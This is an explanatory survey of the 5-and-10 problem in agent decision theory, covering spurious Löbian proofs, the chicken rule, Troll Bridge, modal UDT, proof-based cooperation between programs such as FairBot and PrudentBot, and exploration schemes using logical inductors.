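In Alex Flint's example, an autonomous car can take a fast route and arrive at 1 pm, or a slow route and arrive at 2 pm. It lists all the sentences of the form "if I take the slow route I will arrive at X, and if I take the fast route I will arrive at Y", where X and Y can each be 1 pm, 2 pm or 3 pm. The car shuffles these nine sentences into a random order and tries to prove each in turn, considering proofs of up to a million characters. When it succeeds, it takes the route with the earlier arrival time in that sentence.

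Suppose the first sentence gives 2 pm for the slow route and 3 pm for the fast one. If the car can prove this sentence, it takes the slow route and arrives at 2 pm. The claim about the fast route is true because the car doesn't take that route. If a million characters are enough for the proof, then by Löb's theorem the car can prove the sentence, and its passenger arrives an hour later than necessary.

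This sentence has a one in nine chance of coming first. Some of the other false sentences would be harmless. If the first sentence instead gave 3 pm for the slow route and 1 pm for the fast route, proving it would make the car take the fast route. If it gave 1 pm for the slow route and 3 pm for the fast route, proving it would make the car take the slow route and arrive at 2 pm, so the sentence would be false. A sound theory cannot prove a false sentence, so the car would go on to the next one.

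Estimating each arrival time from a map would be simpler, but Flint suggests why a designer might also want the car to reason about its own program. If the program makes the car take right turns slowly, the car should prefer routes with few right turns. A designer could add a rule about right turns, but a car that could examine its own program would discover such things itself.

### Who first stated the problem

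The faulty reasoning appeared on LessWrong in August 2009, in an example that didn't use the two bills. Eliezer Yudkowsky had posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an outline of a theory in which an agent chooses as if it controlled the output of the computation it carries out, wherever that computation runs. In a comment on the post, Gary Drescher imagined an agent with numbered actions, each worth the same amount as its number. The agent works out that action 7 is worth 7 and then considers action 6. It reasons that it always picks the best action, so if it picked action 6, that action would have to be worth at least 7.

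Yudkowsky replied in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that his theory avoids this inference. Under the theory, the agent imagines the computation's output being set from outside, so it can't infer anything about why it would have chosen action 6. Drescher agreed. The example was only meant to show that a theory must specify which facts to hold fixed when the agent considers an action it won't take.

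The LessWrong wiki's informal version, in which the agent trusts itself to maximise money, has the same structure as Drescher's example. Both depend on the agent assuming that it chooses well. The Löbian version doesn't need that assumption, because its proof uses only the programs' code.

The Löbian version came out of work on updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent picks the rule for acting that has the best expected results given that its algorithm always follows that rule. In August 2010, Slepnev wrote a version of this as a program in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. His agent looks for proofs, up to a maximum length, that "if the agent outputs A, the world outputs U", and chooses the action with the highest U it has found. In Newcomb's problem, it easily proves that taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking two brings $1,000, so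 it takes one.

Slepnev also explained why false premises shouldn't mislead this agent. If it could prove that it won't take some action, it could prove that the action brings any payoff, however high. It would then take the action, and its theory would have proved something false. The same argument applies to what the wiki entry *5-and-10* calls the heavy ghost problem, in which an agent concludes that it will never take the $5, infers that taking it would bring an enormous sum, and so takes it. If the agent's theory is sound, it can't conclude that it will never take the $5 in this way.

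This protection depends on the agent comparing all the payoffs it can prove. A commenter on the 2010 post considered an agent that instead gets probabilities from a separate part of its program. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The separate part could assign 99% probability to the claims that action 1 yields 1 and that action 2 yields 5. The agent would then take action 2, and both claims would be true in the formal sense.

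In March 2012, Slepnev gave a worked example with proofs. The agent receives a proof from another program and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that a certain action is best, the agent takes that action. The other program goes through all possible proofs, looking only for one that favours the worse action. By Löb's theorem it finds one, and the agent accepts it. Vladimir Nesov attributed the failure to "motivated skepticism", since the other program ignores any proof that doesn't favour the worse action. Slepnev was more worried that someone could accidentally build a proof searcher that behaves this way.

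Slepnev worked out the first example of a spurious proof, but credited Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that such proofs are a problem for UDT. A note Fallenstein wrote for a MIRI workshop in December 2013 refers to "what is called the '5-and-10 problem'" and links to the 2009 discussion. Drescher's comment therefore appears to be the earliest statement of the faulty reasoning.

### Whether the agent is rigged

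*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* argues that the Löbian argument either fails or is uninteresting. If the agent stops at the first proof that ranks the actions, the provability of P doesn't guarantee that it takes the $5, since it might find a proof that favours the $10 first. If the agent looks only for a proof of P, its designer has ruled out its taking the $10, and it will either take the $5 or search forever.

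The first half of this objection is correct, and Benson-Tilsen makes the same point about two steps in the derivation. But an agent can go wrong even if it looks for more than one sentence. Demski and Garrabrant's agent acts if it proves any of three sentences, and takes the $10 if it proves none of them. Benson-Tilsen's agent applies the same procedure to both bills, and it still takes the $5 when it searches in certain orders.

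Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* describes a more natural design with the same weakness. The agent has a fallback action, which it takes unless it can prove, within a time limit, that another action is better. If the fallback is taking the $10, the agent might prove that taking the $10 would yield $1 and taking the $5 would yield $5. It would then take the $5, which would make the claim about the $10 vacuously true.

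An agent that only needs a good enough result can avoid the problem. For example, it could look for an action that it can prove brings at least $7 and take it. Such an agent relies only on a claim about the action it takes, so if its theory is sound, it gets at least $7. Fallenstein's other agent goes wrong because it needs to know how much better one action is than another, and it never takes both.

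### Searches of limited length

Löb's theorem is usually stated for proofs of any length, but a real agent can search only proofs up to some limit, such as a million characters. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that such a limit does not by itself prevent the problem.

Let P[k] be a sentence that depends on a number k, and let □ₖP[k] mean that P[k] has a proof of at most k symbols. Critch's theorem, in the form given by *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), can be put like this:

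If a theory proves □ₖP[k] → P[k] for every k above some number k₁, then there is a number k₂ such that P[k] has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above k₂.

Suppose that Demski and Garrabrant's agent checks all proofs of up to k symbols, and let P[k] be the sentence P about this agent. If P[k] has a proof within that limit, the agent finds a proof that favours the $5 and takes the $5, which makes P[k] true. The theory can prove this for every k, so once k is large enough, the agent takes the $5. If k is much smaller, the agent may find no such proof and take the $10.

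The theorem assumes that when a theory can prove a sentence in a certain number of symbols, it can also prove that such a proof exists without using too many more. Critch expects the length of the second proof to be roughly proportional to that of the first in real theorem provers. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that it is enough for the second proof's length to grow no faster than some fixed power of the first's.

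The same paper uses the theorem to show how two copies of a program can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The program cooperates if it can prove, within k symbols, that its opponent will cooperate. For large enough k, each copy finds a proof, and both cooperate. As with the two bills, finding the proof makes its conclusion true, but here the players benefit.

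Nobody has worked out in general how large k has to be. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof given by Löb's theorem must be than the proof of its premise. Without an answer, we can't say whether a million characters would be enough to mislead Flint's car. A designer could keep the limit low and hope it is below the threshold, but that would also stop the agent from finding long, legitimate proofs.

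### Whether "if" means the wrong thing

Another objection is that the agent misunderstands the word "if". In formal logic, "if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs 0" is a material conditional, which means only that the agent doesn't output 10 or the universe outputs 0. Someone choosing between two bills wants to know what would happen if they took the $10, and the fact that they won't take it doesn't answer that question.

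Researchers who study the problem largely agree that the material conditional needs to be replaced. Benson-Tilsen notes that logical implication need not match the intuitive idea of a counterfactual. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs an account of counterpossibles, which are claims about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. The difficulty is finding a replacement that still lets the proof-searching agents do what they were designed to do.

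*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that the agent should reason about modified copies of itself. To value the $10, it would consider a copy that is identical except that it takes the $10 in this one decision. Because the copy really does take the $10, the agent can't prove arbitrary claims about what follows. This solves the original problem, but a commenter points out that it does so by separating the agent's decision from everything else.

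Benson-Tilsen considers a similar approach, in which the agent works out the value the universe would return for each possible way of acting, and agrees that it gives the right answers in simple universes. But the proof-searching model was meant for studying agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might run a copy of the agent's program. If the agent imagines changing its own output but not the copy's, it will treat the contents of the opaque box as fixed and take both boxes. To avoid this, it needs a way to work out what else in the world would change with its choice.

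Another possibility is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the assumptions about knowledge and belief that lead to Löb's theorem in logics with self-referring sentences, and presents two logics that avoid the theorem. Using either logic would block the Löbian argument, but it wouldn't change the meaning of "if". If an agent found out in some other way that it was going to take the $5, such as by tracing through its own code, it could still prove that taking the $10 would bring nothing.

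A designer might also tell the agent to ignore any proof about its own action. Garrabrant gives a counterexample in the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), by abramdemski and Garrabrant. The agent has a twin with the same source code, and each chooses between the $5 and the $10. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The agent ignores proofs about its own action, but it can still prove things about its twin.

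The agent can prove that the twin will make the same choice it does, and so that taking the $10 would bring $10. But if the twin provably takes the $5, the agent can also prove that taking the $10 would bring nothing. Garrabrant assumes that an agent with two conflicting valuations takes the $5 by default. The twin runs the same program, so it does the same. A proof that the twin takes the $5 would therefore lead both to take it, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

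## Agents that do whatever they prove they will not do

An agent that follows the chicken rule looks for proofs about its own action, rather than ignoring them, and acts against any it finds. If it ever proves that it won't take the $10, it takes the $10.

### Proof-based updateless decision theory

The rule was meant to repair agents that follow proof-based updateless decision theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) states the theory as a short algorithm. Its inputs are the source code of an agent and of its environment, a list of outcomes from best to worst, and a list of policies the agent could follow. In the example with the two bills, the agent observes nothing before choosing, so a policy is just an action.

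```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each policy:
        if Peano Arithmetic proves "if the agent follows this policy,
        the environment yields this outcome":
            return this policy
return the first policy on the list
```

Like Benson-Tilsen's agent, the algorithm relies on an oracle to determine which sentences are provable. Soares and Fallenstein use a halting oracle, which determines whether a program will ever stop, and so whether a search for a proof would succeed. They accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical method.

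In one of their examples, a blackmailer can predict an agent perfectly by reading its code. The blackmailer has a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and releases it only if the agent would pay. The best outcome for the agent is to lose nothing, which paying rules out because the blackmailer would foresee the payment and release the virus. Peano Arithmetic can prove that refusing leads to the best outcome, because the blackmailer's prediction depends on the same code and so is also a refusal. The algorithm therefore refuses. Nobody has to tell it where the environment contains a copy of the agent, because the proof already accounts for the copy.

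This version of the theory also works for the two bills. The algorithm starts with the outcome "$10" and might first check whether taking the $5 brings $10. If Peano Arithmetic proved that, the agent would take the $5 and get $5, so Peano Arithmetic would have proved something false. Because Peano Arithmetic is sound, this cannot happen. The algorithm goes on to prove that taking the $10 brings $10, and the agent takes it. Like the agent that settles for any action worth at least $7, this agent relies only on a claim about the action it takes, but it tries the highest target first.

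The guarantee disappears when the algorithm evaluates a different program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in an environment where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Peano Arithmetic proves that the program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Medium", the result is 3. The algorithm may then name Medium as the program's best policy. Soares and Fallenstein take this as a reason to doubt that logical implication is the right way to express what would happen if a program did something else.

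### The chicken rule

The algorithm never compares the values of two actions. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an agent that does:

1. If the theory proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each action that the theory proves the action would bring. If some action has none, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

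Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Vladimir Nesov had formulated earlier that year. Slepnev called it "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

With the two bills, the rule removes the spurious proof:

- The universe's code pays $10 to an agent that takes the $10. The theory can prove this without examining the agent.
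- Suppose the theory also proved that taking the $10 brings $0. Since a payoff can't be both $10 and $0, the theory would prove that the agent does not take the $10.
- By step 1, the agent would then take the $10.
- The theory would have proved something false, which a sound theory cannot do.

The same argument applies to the $5, so the agent finds only the true payoffs and takes the $10. Löb's theorem can no longer be used to construct the spurious proof. The original argument relied on the premise that if the false valuation is provable, the agent takes the $5 and so makes the valuation true. Now a proof of the false valuation would lead the agent to take the $10, which would make the valuation false.

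The argument requires the theory to be sound, not just consistent, because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. For example, adding the false axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano Arithmetic produces a consistent theory. The agent can't establish the soundness of its own theory, so it can't prove that it will find only the true payoffs. Slepnev can prove this because he reasons from outside the theory and can assume that it is sound. The agent is still deterministic, but its own theory can't prove what it will do.

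Step 1 also requires the agent to know that no proof about its action exists, which is why Slepnev uses an oracle. An agent without one can search for proofs up to a length limit, but the limit must be higher in step 1 than in step 2. Suppose step 2 covers proofs of up to a million characters, and the true value of the $10 has a proof of 1,000 characters. Combining the true valuation with a spurious one whose proof is a million characters long would give a proof, slightly over 1,001,000 characters long, that the agent doesn't take the $10. If step 1 covers two million characters, the agent will find that proof and take the $10. If step 1 also stops at a million, the agent might miss it. Slepnev disliked such limits because nothing in the universe's code determines what they should be.

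Benson-Tilsen shows that the chicken rule is hard to avoid. For agents that check a list of possible payoffs for each action, the only order that guarantees the best choice in every such universe puts the highest possible payoff first on every list. If an agent with these lists could prove that it won't take some action, it would record the highest payoff for that action and then take the action, much as the chicken rule requires.

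Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unappealing, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. For agents that use probabilities, the obvious equivalent is to take any action they assign probability 0. In one framework, this rule might only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction.

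### A version in modal logic

Proofs about programs that search for proofs quickly become messy, so researchers often replace the programs with formulas of provability logic. Sentences in this logic contain only basic statements, connectives such as "and" and "if", and the provability symbol □. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a player in a game a modal agent if its action depends only on whether certain statements about its opponent's actions are provable. The agents' formulas may refer to each other in a circle, but as long as each agent refers to the other's action only inside a □, the formulas have exactly one solution, and a computer can find it.

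Modal UDT is the version of Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm written in this logic. Fallenstein's *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal decision theory on *provably extensional* problems, in which any two agents that take the same action provably get the same outcome. Newcomb's problem is provably extensional if the predictor runs the agent's program.

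The proof assumes that modal UDT uses true axioms strong enough to prove which action the rival takes and what outcome it gets. Since the problem is provably extensional, modal UDT can prove that it would get the same outcome by taking the same action. It checks outcomes from best to worst, so it either acts on this proof or has already acted on a proof of an outcome at least as good. Because its axioms are true, it gets the outcome it proved. One possible rival always takes the best action, so modal UDT with strong enough axioms gets the best outcome available.

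According to a comment on the post, Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that the extra axioms need not be tailored to the problem. One can instead add the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, then the axiom that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on for enough steps. According to the same discussion, the result should also hold for a version with the chicken rule.

No single version of modal UDT is best on every provably extensional problem, because someone can design a problem against any given version. In that problem, an agent wins only if its action differs from the one that version would take. The version itself therefore always loses, while an agent that simply takes the other action wins. A version with stronger axioms can also win, but it loses on the problem designed against it.

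The result also doesn't cover problems in which the environment predicts the agent by finding a proof. Suppose that in one problem an agent wins only if Peano Arithmetic proves that it goes left, and in another it wins only if Peano Arithmetic proves that it goes right. Either problem is easy by itself, since an agent can always go left or always go right. But no modal decision theory wins both:

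- If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, every sentence would be provable. The agent's action depends only on what is provable, so it would do the same thing in both problems.
- Peano Arithmetic can prove this. If it also proved that the agent goes left in one problem and right in the other, it would prove its own consistency.
- By Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot do that.

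### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule blocks one kind of Löbian proof but not another. Abram Demski describes an example called Troll Bridge, based on work by Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0. If the agent crosses and Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so an agent that crossed would get 10.

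Suppose the agent uses Slepnev's three steps, and in step 1 first checks for a proof that it doesn't cross. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent's theory can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that Q is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent can't have crossed after comparing payoffs. If it had reached that stage, it would have found −10 for crossing and 0 for staying off.
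3. It must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, which means that Peano Arithmetic proves that it doesn't cross.
4. Peano Arithmetic can also prove that such a proof exists and that the rule then makes the agent cross. It therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so it is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. So if Q is provable, Q is true.
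6. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent finds the proof of Q and stays off the bridge. The chicken rule doesn't apply, because the theory never proves that the agent stays off. It proves only that the agent crosses if and only if Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent.

An agent that acts only on proofs can reasonably refuse to cross, because the bridge is safe only if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and the agent can't prove that it is. But the value it gives to crossing seems wrong, because it is certain that the bridge would blow up when it should arguably be unsure. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which contains an earlier form of the problem, traces the mistake to reasoning backwards from the action to its cause. The agent supposes that it crosses, infers what must have happened in its proof search, and concludes that arithmetic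 is inconsistent. CDT blocks such inferences by cutting the connection between an action and its causes, but nobody has a good equivalent for logical reasoning.

Mathematical models of the theory show how the rule leads to this. A model is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true, and any sentence the theory can't disprove is true in at least one model. The chicken rule ensures that every action is taken in at least one model, so the agent always has a model in which to value the action. But if the agent doesn't really take an action, then in the models where it does, it "proves" that it won't and does so anyway. This is harmless with the two bills, because taking the $10 still gets the agent $10 in those models, but the troll's behaviour depends on what has gone wrong in them.

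One can defend the agent's reasoning, since a proof that crossing is safe would also prove the theory's own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. But similar reasoning would lead a chess player to assume that only a madman would make an unusual move, and that all the later moves would therefore be terrible. The player would then reject good moves without working out how the opponent could reply. The agent that expected to go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it made a similar mistake.

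In a version with probabilities, the mistake leaves the agent worse off. The agent is certain of everything its theory proves. If it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses, and if it gives staying off a probability of 0, it stays off. Otherwise it chooses the action with the higher expected value, and stays off if they tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of 0.

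Suppose again that Q is provable. The agent then values crossing at −10, so it would cross only because of the rule about probability 0, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is therefore provable, and the agent does not cross.

If the agent instead thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion, crossing would have an expected value of 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−10) = 9.98. It never makes this calculation, because it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion. It would stay off the bridge and give up 10 even if the troll took away only a millionth of a unit.

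This proof assumes that the agent believes everything that is provable. A real reasoner may not have found the proof of Q, and then we can't infer how it values crossing from the fact that the proof exists. Demski thinks the argument still works for an agent that respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one, but a commenter objected that showing the proof exists already requires the stronger assumption.

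Abandoning the chicken rule would bring back the original spurious proofs, which arise in much more ordinary problems than Troll Bridge. A designer could keep the rule and accept occasional failures on problems like Troll Bridge, or look for an account of counterfactuals that makes the rule unnecessary.

### The cost to cooperation

An agent that defies proofs about itself is also hard for other agents to predict by proof. A reader commenting on *Predictable Exploration* describes the rule as cutting every logical link it can between the agent and whatever might predict it. This helps in games such as matching pennies, where an opponent wins by guessing the agent's move, but it may hurt in the prisoner's dilemma, where a partner may need a short argument about what the agent will do before it will cooperate.

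Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot that relies on such arguments. It is the program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will, now using Peano Arithmetic with no limit on proof length. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, no opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are not exact copies, for example because different people wrote them in different programming languages. Let A mean that one FairBot cooperates and B that the other does:

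- By the definition of FairBot, □A → B and □B → A.
- If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true.
- By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable, and both programs cooperate.

An earlier program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates only with opponents whose source code is identical to its own, so it would defect against a version of itself that differed only in a trivial detail.

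Suppose FairBot plays against an agent that uses the chicken rule with Peano Arithmetic. FairBot needs a proof that the agent cooperates. Such a proof would also show that the agent doesn't defect, so the chicken rule would make the agent defect. A sound theory therefore contains no such proof, and FairBot defects. Suppose each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. The agent then gets at most 1.

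A partner with a stronger theory might be able to predict the agent, but this doesn't necessarily restore cooperation. To assign a value to defecting, the agent would have to prove in its own theory that the partner won't find a proof that the agent cooperates. The agent generally can't prove that a stronger theory lacks a given proof, so it may be unable to assign that value.

Slepnev notes that under this rule his agent still cooperates with an exact copy of itself when the payoffs are symmetrical. The agent can prove that both copies will act alike, so cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 1, without proving which action they will take. In the discussion of the post, he described games between different algorithms as moderately difficult and said he did not know how to approach games with unequal payoffs.

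FairBot doesn't need the chicken rule because it doesn't evaluate what would happen if it acted differently. As a result, it cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could defect and get 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects.

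| Opponent | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Defects |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Agent with the chicken rule | Defects | Defects |

PrudentBot uses a stronger theory for its test involving DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But an inconsistent theory would prove that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot must assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent to prove that FairBot defects. Without this assumption, PrudentBot would also be unable to cooperate with itself.

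### Weakening the logic

Both the spurious proof about the two bills and the proof about the bridge use Löb's theorem, so a designer might give the agent a logic in which the theorem doesn't hold. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* lists four conditions that together produce the theorem. In terms of belief, they are:

- *Self-reference*: the agent can consider sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then Santa is real".
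- *Distribution*: if the agent believes P and believes "if P, then Q", it believes Q.
- *Necessitation*: the agent believes everything that its logic proves.
- *Positive introspection*: if the agent believes P, it believes that it believes P.

The most common logic of knowledge, S5, meets these conditions if it allows self-reference. It also has an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. By necessitation, the agent knows this axiom, so it knows that "if I know that Santa is real, then Santa is real". Löb's theorem then implies that it knows Santa is real, and the same argument works for any sentence. The usual logic of belief fails in a similar way, because its axiom that beliefs are consistent leads the agent to believe a contradiction.

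At least one of these conditions must therefore be dropped. Distribution and necessitation are part of every standard modal logic, and Seth Ahrenbach, the paper's author, argues that a logic for humanlike agents must allow self-reference, so positive introspection is the natural one to drop. Ahrenbach also considers dropping the axiom that knowledge is true, which would let the agent keep Löb's theorem, but leaves this for future work because it would abandon a basic assumption about knowledge.

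A person can plausibly lack positive introspection, since people have beliefs they haven't noticed. Positive introspection is harder to remove from an agent that searches for proofs, because any theory that can carry out simple calculations can check a proof and confirm that it exists. The bridge argument uses this ability when Peano Arithmetic, having proved that the agent doesn't cross, also proves that this proof exists. Using a theory without this ability would block the argument, but the agent would then find it harder to reason about other programs that search for proofs, including its own copies.

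The change would also remove the argument that FairBots cooperate with each other. Each would still look for a proof that the other cooperates, but Löb's theorem would no longer supply one. Unless they found a proof in some other way, both would defect.

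## Random exploration

The chicken rule helps an agent that has a full description of its universe and reasons about it by proof. Many agents have no such description and must learn the results of their actions from experience. Such an agent gets evidence about the $10 only by taking it. Under *epsilon-exploration*, the agent takes a random action with a small probability, epsilon, regardless of which action it estimates is best.

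Suppose an agent faces the two bills round after round and starts out believing that the $10 is worth nothing. If it only follows its estimates, it takes the $5 every time and never discovers the mistake. Now suppose it acts at random with probability epsilon = 0.01, divided equally between the two actions. It then takes the $10 at random with probability 0.005, or about once in 200 rounds. The first time it does so, it gets $10, corrects its estimate, and from then on takes the $10 by choice. It still takes the $5 at random about once in 200 rounds, which costs it 2.5 cents a round on average.

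That is a small drawback, but *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that an agent making many different decisions could face one in which a random action is disastrous.

### Logical inductors

A deterministic program has no source of randomness, so an agent that knows its own code might work out in advance when it will explore. Garrabrant's agents avoid this by using a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before it can prove or refute them.

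*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of a logical sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A slow theorem prover gradually settles which shares pay. A program that sets these prices is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the program kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for large n. A trader could profit by selling those shares, since only about a tenth of them would pay. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

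A deterministic program's output is also a mathematical fact, so a logical inductor can give an agent probabilities for its own actions. The inductor does not choose actions. The obvious way to build an agent that uses one is to have the agent take whichever bill has the higher expected payoff, conditional on taking it.

This agent can get stuck on the $5 because bets about the $10 are void whenever it takes the $5. One trader with most of the market's money can keep the agent stuck by betting that taking the $10 earns nothing, since no other trader is rich enough to move the price.

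One reader of Garrabrant's post asked whether it would be enough to make the market assign each action a probability of at least epsilon, without making the agent take it. Another replied that the rich trader would still lose no money, because a bet on an action is void if the agent doesn't take that action, however likely the market thought it was. For the trader to lose money, the agent has to take the $10 sometimes.

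Garrabrant shows how a program without dice can do this in the talk *What Would I Do? Self-Prediction in Simple Algorithms*. The agent follows one rule before all others: if the probability it assigns to taking the $10 is below 0.005, it takes the $10. Traders keep that probability close to 0.005 for as long as the agent otherwise prefers the $5:

- If the price of "the agent takes the $10" stayed below half a cent, the agent would take the $10 every time, and a trader could get rich by buying the shares.
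- If the price stayed well above half a cent, the agent would take the $5 every time, and a trader could get rich by selling them.

The agent therefore takes the $10 in about 1 round in 200, at times that no fast strategy can predict. The rule resembles the chicken rule, but it responds to confident forecasts as well as proofs, and the agent sometimes actually takes the unlikely action. The rich trader then loses money whenever it has bet against the $10, and eventually it can no longer hold the price down.

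### Exploration that the agent can foresee

Suppose a lamp comes on in every exploration round. The agent soon learns that taking the $10 yields $10 when the lamp is on. It has never taken the $10 with the lamp off, so nothing it observes will contradict its belief that the $10 is worthless then. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent that knows it isn't about to explore can treat exploration as a different case and fail to generalise from it.

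The rich trader could exploit the lamp by betting against the $10 only when the lamp is off, since all of those bets would be void. This is why Demski and Garrabrant recommend an exploration rule based on self-prediction. Under such a rule, the agent can never be sure of taking the $5, because being sure would make it take the $10.

### Why uncertainty is not enough

An agent can be unsure of its action without exploring, like the one that expected to go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. Exploration adds a harmless cause for the unusual action, but damage is still a possible cause, so the value the agent expects from that action depends on how common each cause is.

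Suppose an agent normally takes the $5. It takes the $10 either through exploration, which is worth 10, or through a malfunction, which does so much other damage that the result is worth −100. Malfunctions are r times as common as explorations, so for every exploration there are r malfunctions:

Value of the $10 = (10 − 100r) / (1 + r)

| Malfunctions per exploration (r) | Value of taking the $10 |
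|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 8.91 |
| 0.05 | 4.76 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | −45 |

The value falls below 5 once r exceeds 5/105, or about 0.048, so one malfunction for every 20 explorations is enough to keep the agent choosing the $5. Only the ratio matters, however rare both events are. If the agent explores once in a million rounds and malfunctions once in ten million, r is 0.1 and the $10 looks worthless.

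A common proposal for avoiding division by zero is to add a little noise to the agent's actions, calculate the conditional values, and then let the noise shrink to zero. This always gives the agent a value, but the value depends on the kind of noise. If the noise consists only of exploration, the value of the $10 is 10 at every level of noise, so it is also 10 in the limit. If explorations and malfunctions become rarer together, with r fixed at 0.1, the limit is 0. If the designer reduces exploration to zero while the malfunction rate stays the same, the limit is −100.

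*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) makes the proposal rigorous for a case where the noise is harmless. Its agent follows EDT and gets its conditional probabilities from an idealised device that answers questions about a world containing both the agent and the device. The device must answer accurately, but any answer counts as accurate when the condition has probability zero. This allows two consistent outcomes, one in which the agent always takes the $10 and another in which it always takes the $5 because the device gives a low value for the $10.

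The outcome in which the agent takes the $5 is extremely unstable. If the agent has any chance of taking the $10, the device must report the $10's true value, and the agent switches. The post therefore accepts only devices that are limits of noisy ones, in which every pattern of answers has nonzero probability. It proves that such a device exists and that an agent using it always takes the $10. Game theorists use a similar idea, trembling-hand equilibrium, in which players make mistakes with a probability that shrinks to zero.

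In that model, the device already takes account of how the payoff depends on the action, so a vanishing chance of taking the $10 is enough. An agent that must learn the payoff needs actual trials. It can still explore less and less, which is worth doing because an agent with a fixed epsilon never stops losing its 2.5 cents a round. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits the idea to Garrabrant, works out how quickly the rate may fall:

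- Exploring with probability 1/2ⁿ in round n is too little. The expected number of explorations over all time is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is only 1, so a rich trader can bet against a good action forever and lose a limited amount.
- Exploring with probability 1/n looks better, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But a trader could bet only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the probabilities again add up to 1.
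- A schedule that works gives a positive weight to every set of rounds that a fast program can pick out, with the weights adding up to 1. In the kth round of each set, the agent explores with a probability of at least the set's weight divided by k. Exploration then never runs out on any of these sets, although the overall rate falls to zero.

The schedule assumes that actions have only short-term effects. If one action would destroy everything of value forever, the agent should never take it, but a schedule that tries every action infinitely often will eventually take it. The agent must also find out often enough and soon enough whether it explored, a condition that *A Difficulty with Density-Zero Exploration* describes in detail.

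A falling exploration rate can also make malfunctions matter again. Suppose hardware faults occur once in a million rounds. While the agent takes the $10 at random once in 200 rounds, r is 0.0002 and the $10 is worth 9.98. If the agent were still taking the $5 when exploration had fallen to once in 100,000 rounds, r would be 0.1. An agent that had learned early on to take the $10 would avoid this problem, because most of its evidence about the $10 would come from ordinary rounds.

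### Unpredictable acts and settled habits

By exploring, an agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. The same action may have different consequences if the agent takes it habitually. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants to hire someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it.

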